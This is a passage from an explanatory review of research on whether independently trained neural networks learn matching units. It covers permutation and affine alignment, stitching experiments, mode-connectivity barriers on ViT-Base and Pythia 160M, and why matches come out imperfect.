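The paper allows a different L for each layer but doesn't calculate any of them. With L = 2, k = 10, d = 3,072 and θ = 0.9, for example, the bound gives a guarantee only if e is below about 0.005. Without measured values of L, we can't tell whether the theorem is useful for trained networks.

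Affine maps worked much better than group maps in the stitching experiments, but this doesn't refute the theory. Weak alignment requires the map to reproduce all of the second network's pre-activations, whereas the stitched network only had to classify images correctly. Some channels may also have been redundant.

The theory fits one feature of the transformer results. Yamins and Nayebi predict that units inside MLPs can align but residual-stream coordinates need not, and Li and Shen had to rotate the residual stream to reduce the barriers. But Yamins and Nayebi's main proofs cover ReLU and softplus, and they only expect the argument to extend to activations such as GELU.

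Whether trained networks are minimal is also uncertain. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving. This improvement shows that extra capacity helps, but not how many units a task requires in each layer. They propose pruning units or retraining with narrower layers to find out.

Independently trained networks with few hidden units can still differ if the inputs barely constrain those units. The earlier XOR networks had only two hidden units but reached dissimilar solutions because their four input points left the function unconstrained almost everywhere.

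### Explanations for imperfect matches

Part of the mismatch comes from the search failing to find the best alignment. Li and Shen prove that adjusting both models allows no better alignment than adjusting only one. Yet adjusting both reduced the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 on ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 on Pythia 160M. Since the best possible barrier is the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from optimization. The reported barriers are therefore upper bounds on the lowest barrier the symmetries allow. Running the same method on a model and a scrambled copy of it would show how much error the search leaves when a perfect match exists.

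The networks also learn different functions. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers that are each 91.3% accurate can disagree on up to 17.4% of the images, and no function-preserving weight change can remove such a disagreement.

Features may also be spread over several units. One network might represent two features in separate units while another represents them as two mixtures. An affine map can undo the mixing, but a permutation can't. Yamins and Nayebi cite Li and colleagues (2015), who found that some features matched between single units while others matched only as subspaces with different bases. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also reports that soft permutations, which let one unit match several, improved performance.

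Finally, two units can behave alike on the data even if their weights look unrelated. If every input has x_1 = x_2, the incoming rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) always give the same pre-activation although they are perpendicular. The match would be visible in the units' activations but not in their rows. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for inputs that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and shows that networks can have many approximately equivalent solutions even when their design rules out exact permutation symmetry.

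Weight decay reduces this freedom by favouring the shortest row with the same effect, which here is (1, 1). In Bürgin and colleagues' asymmetric layers, some weights are fixed, so different units may need different amounts of trainable weight to compute the same feature. If every reassignment of features would take much more trainable weight, separate training runs tend to give each feature to the same unit, and we may not need to reorder the units before averaging the networks' weights.
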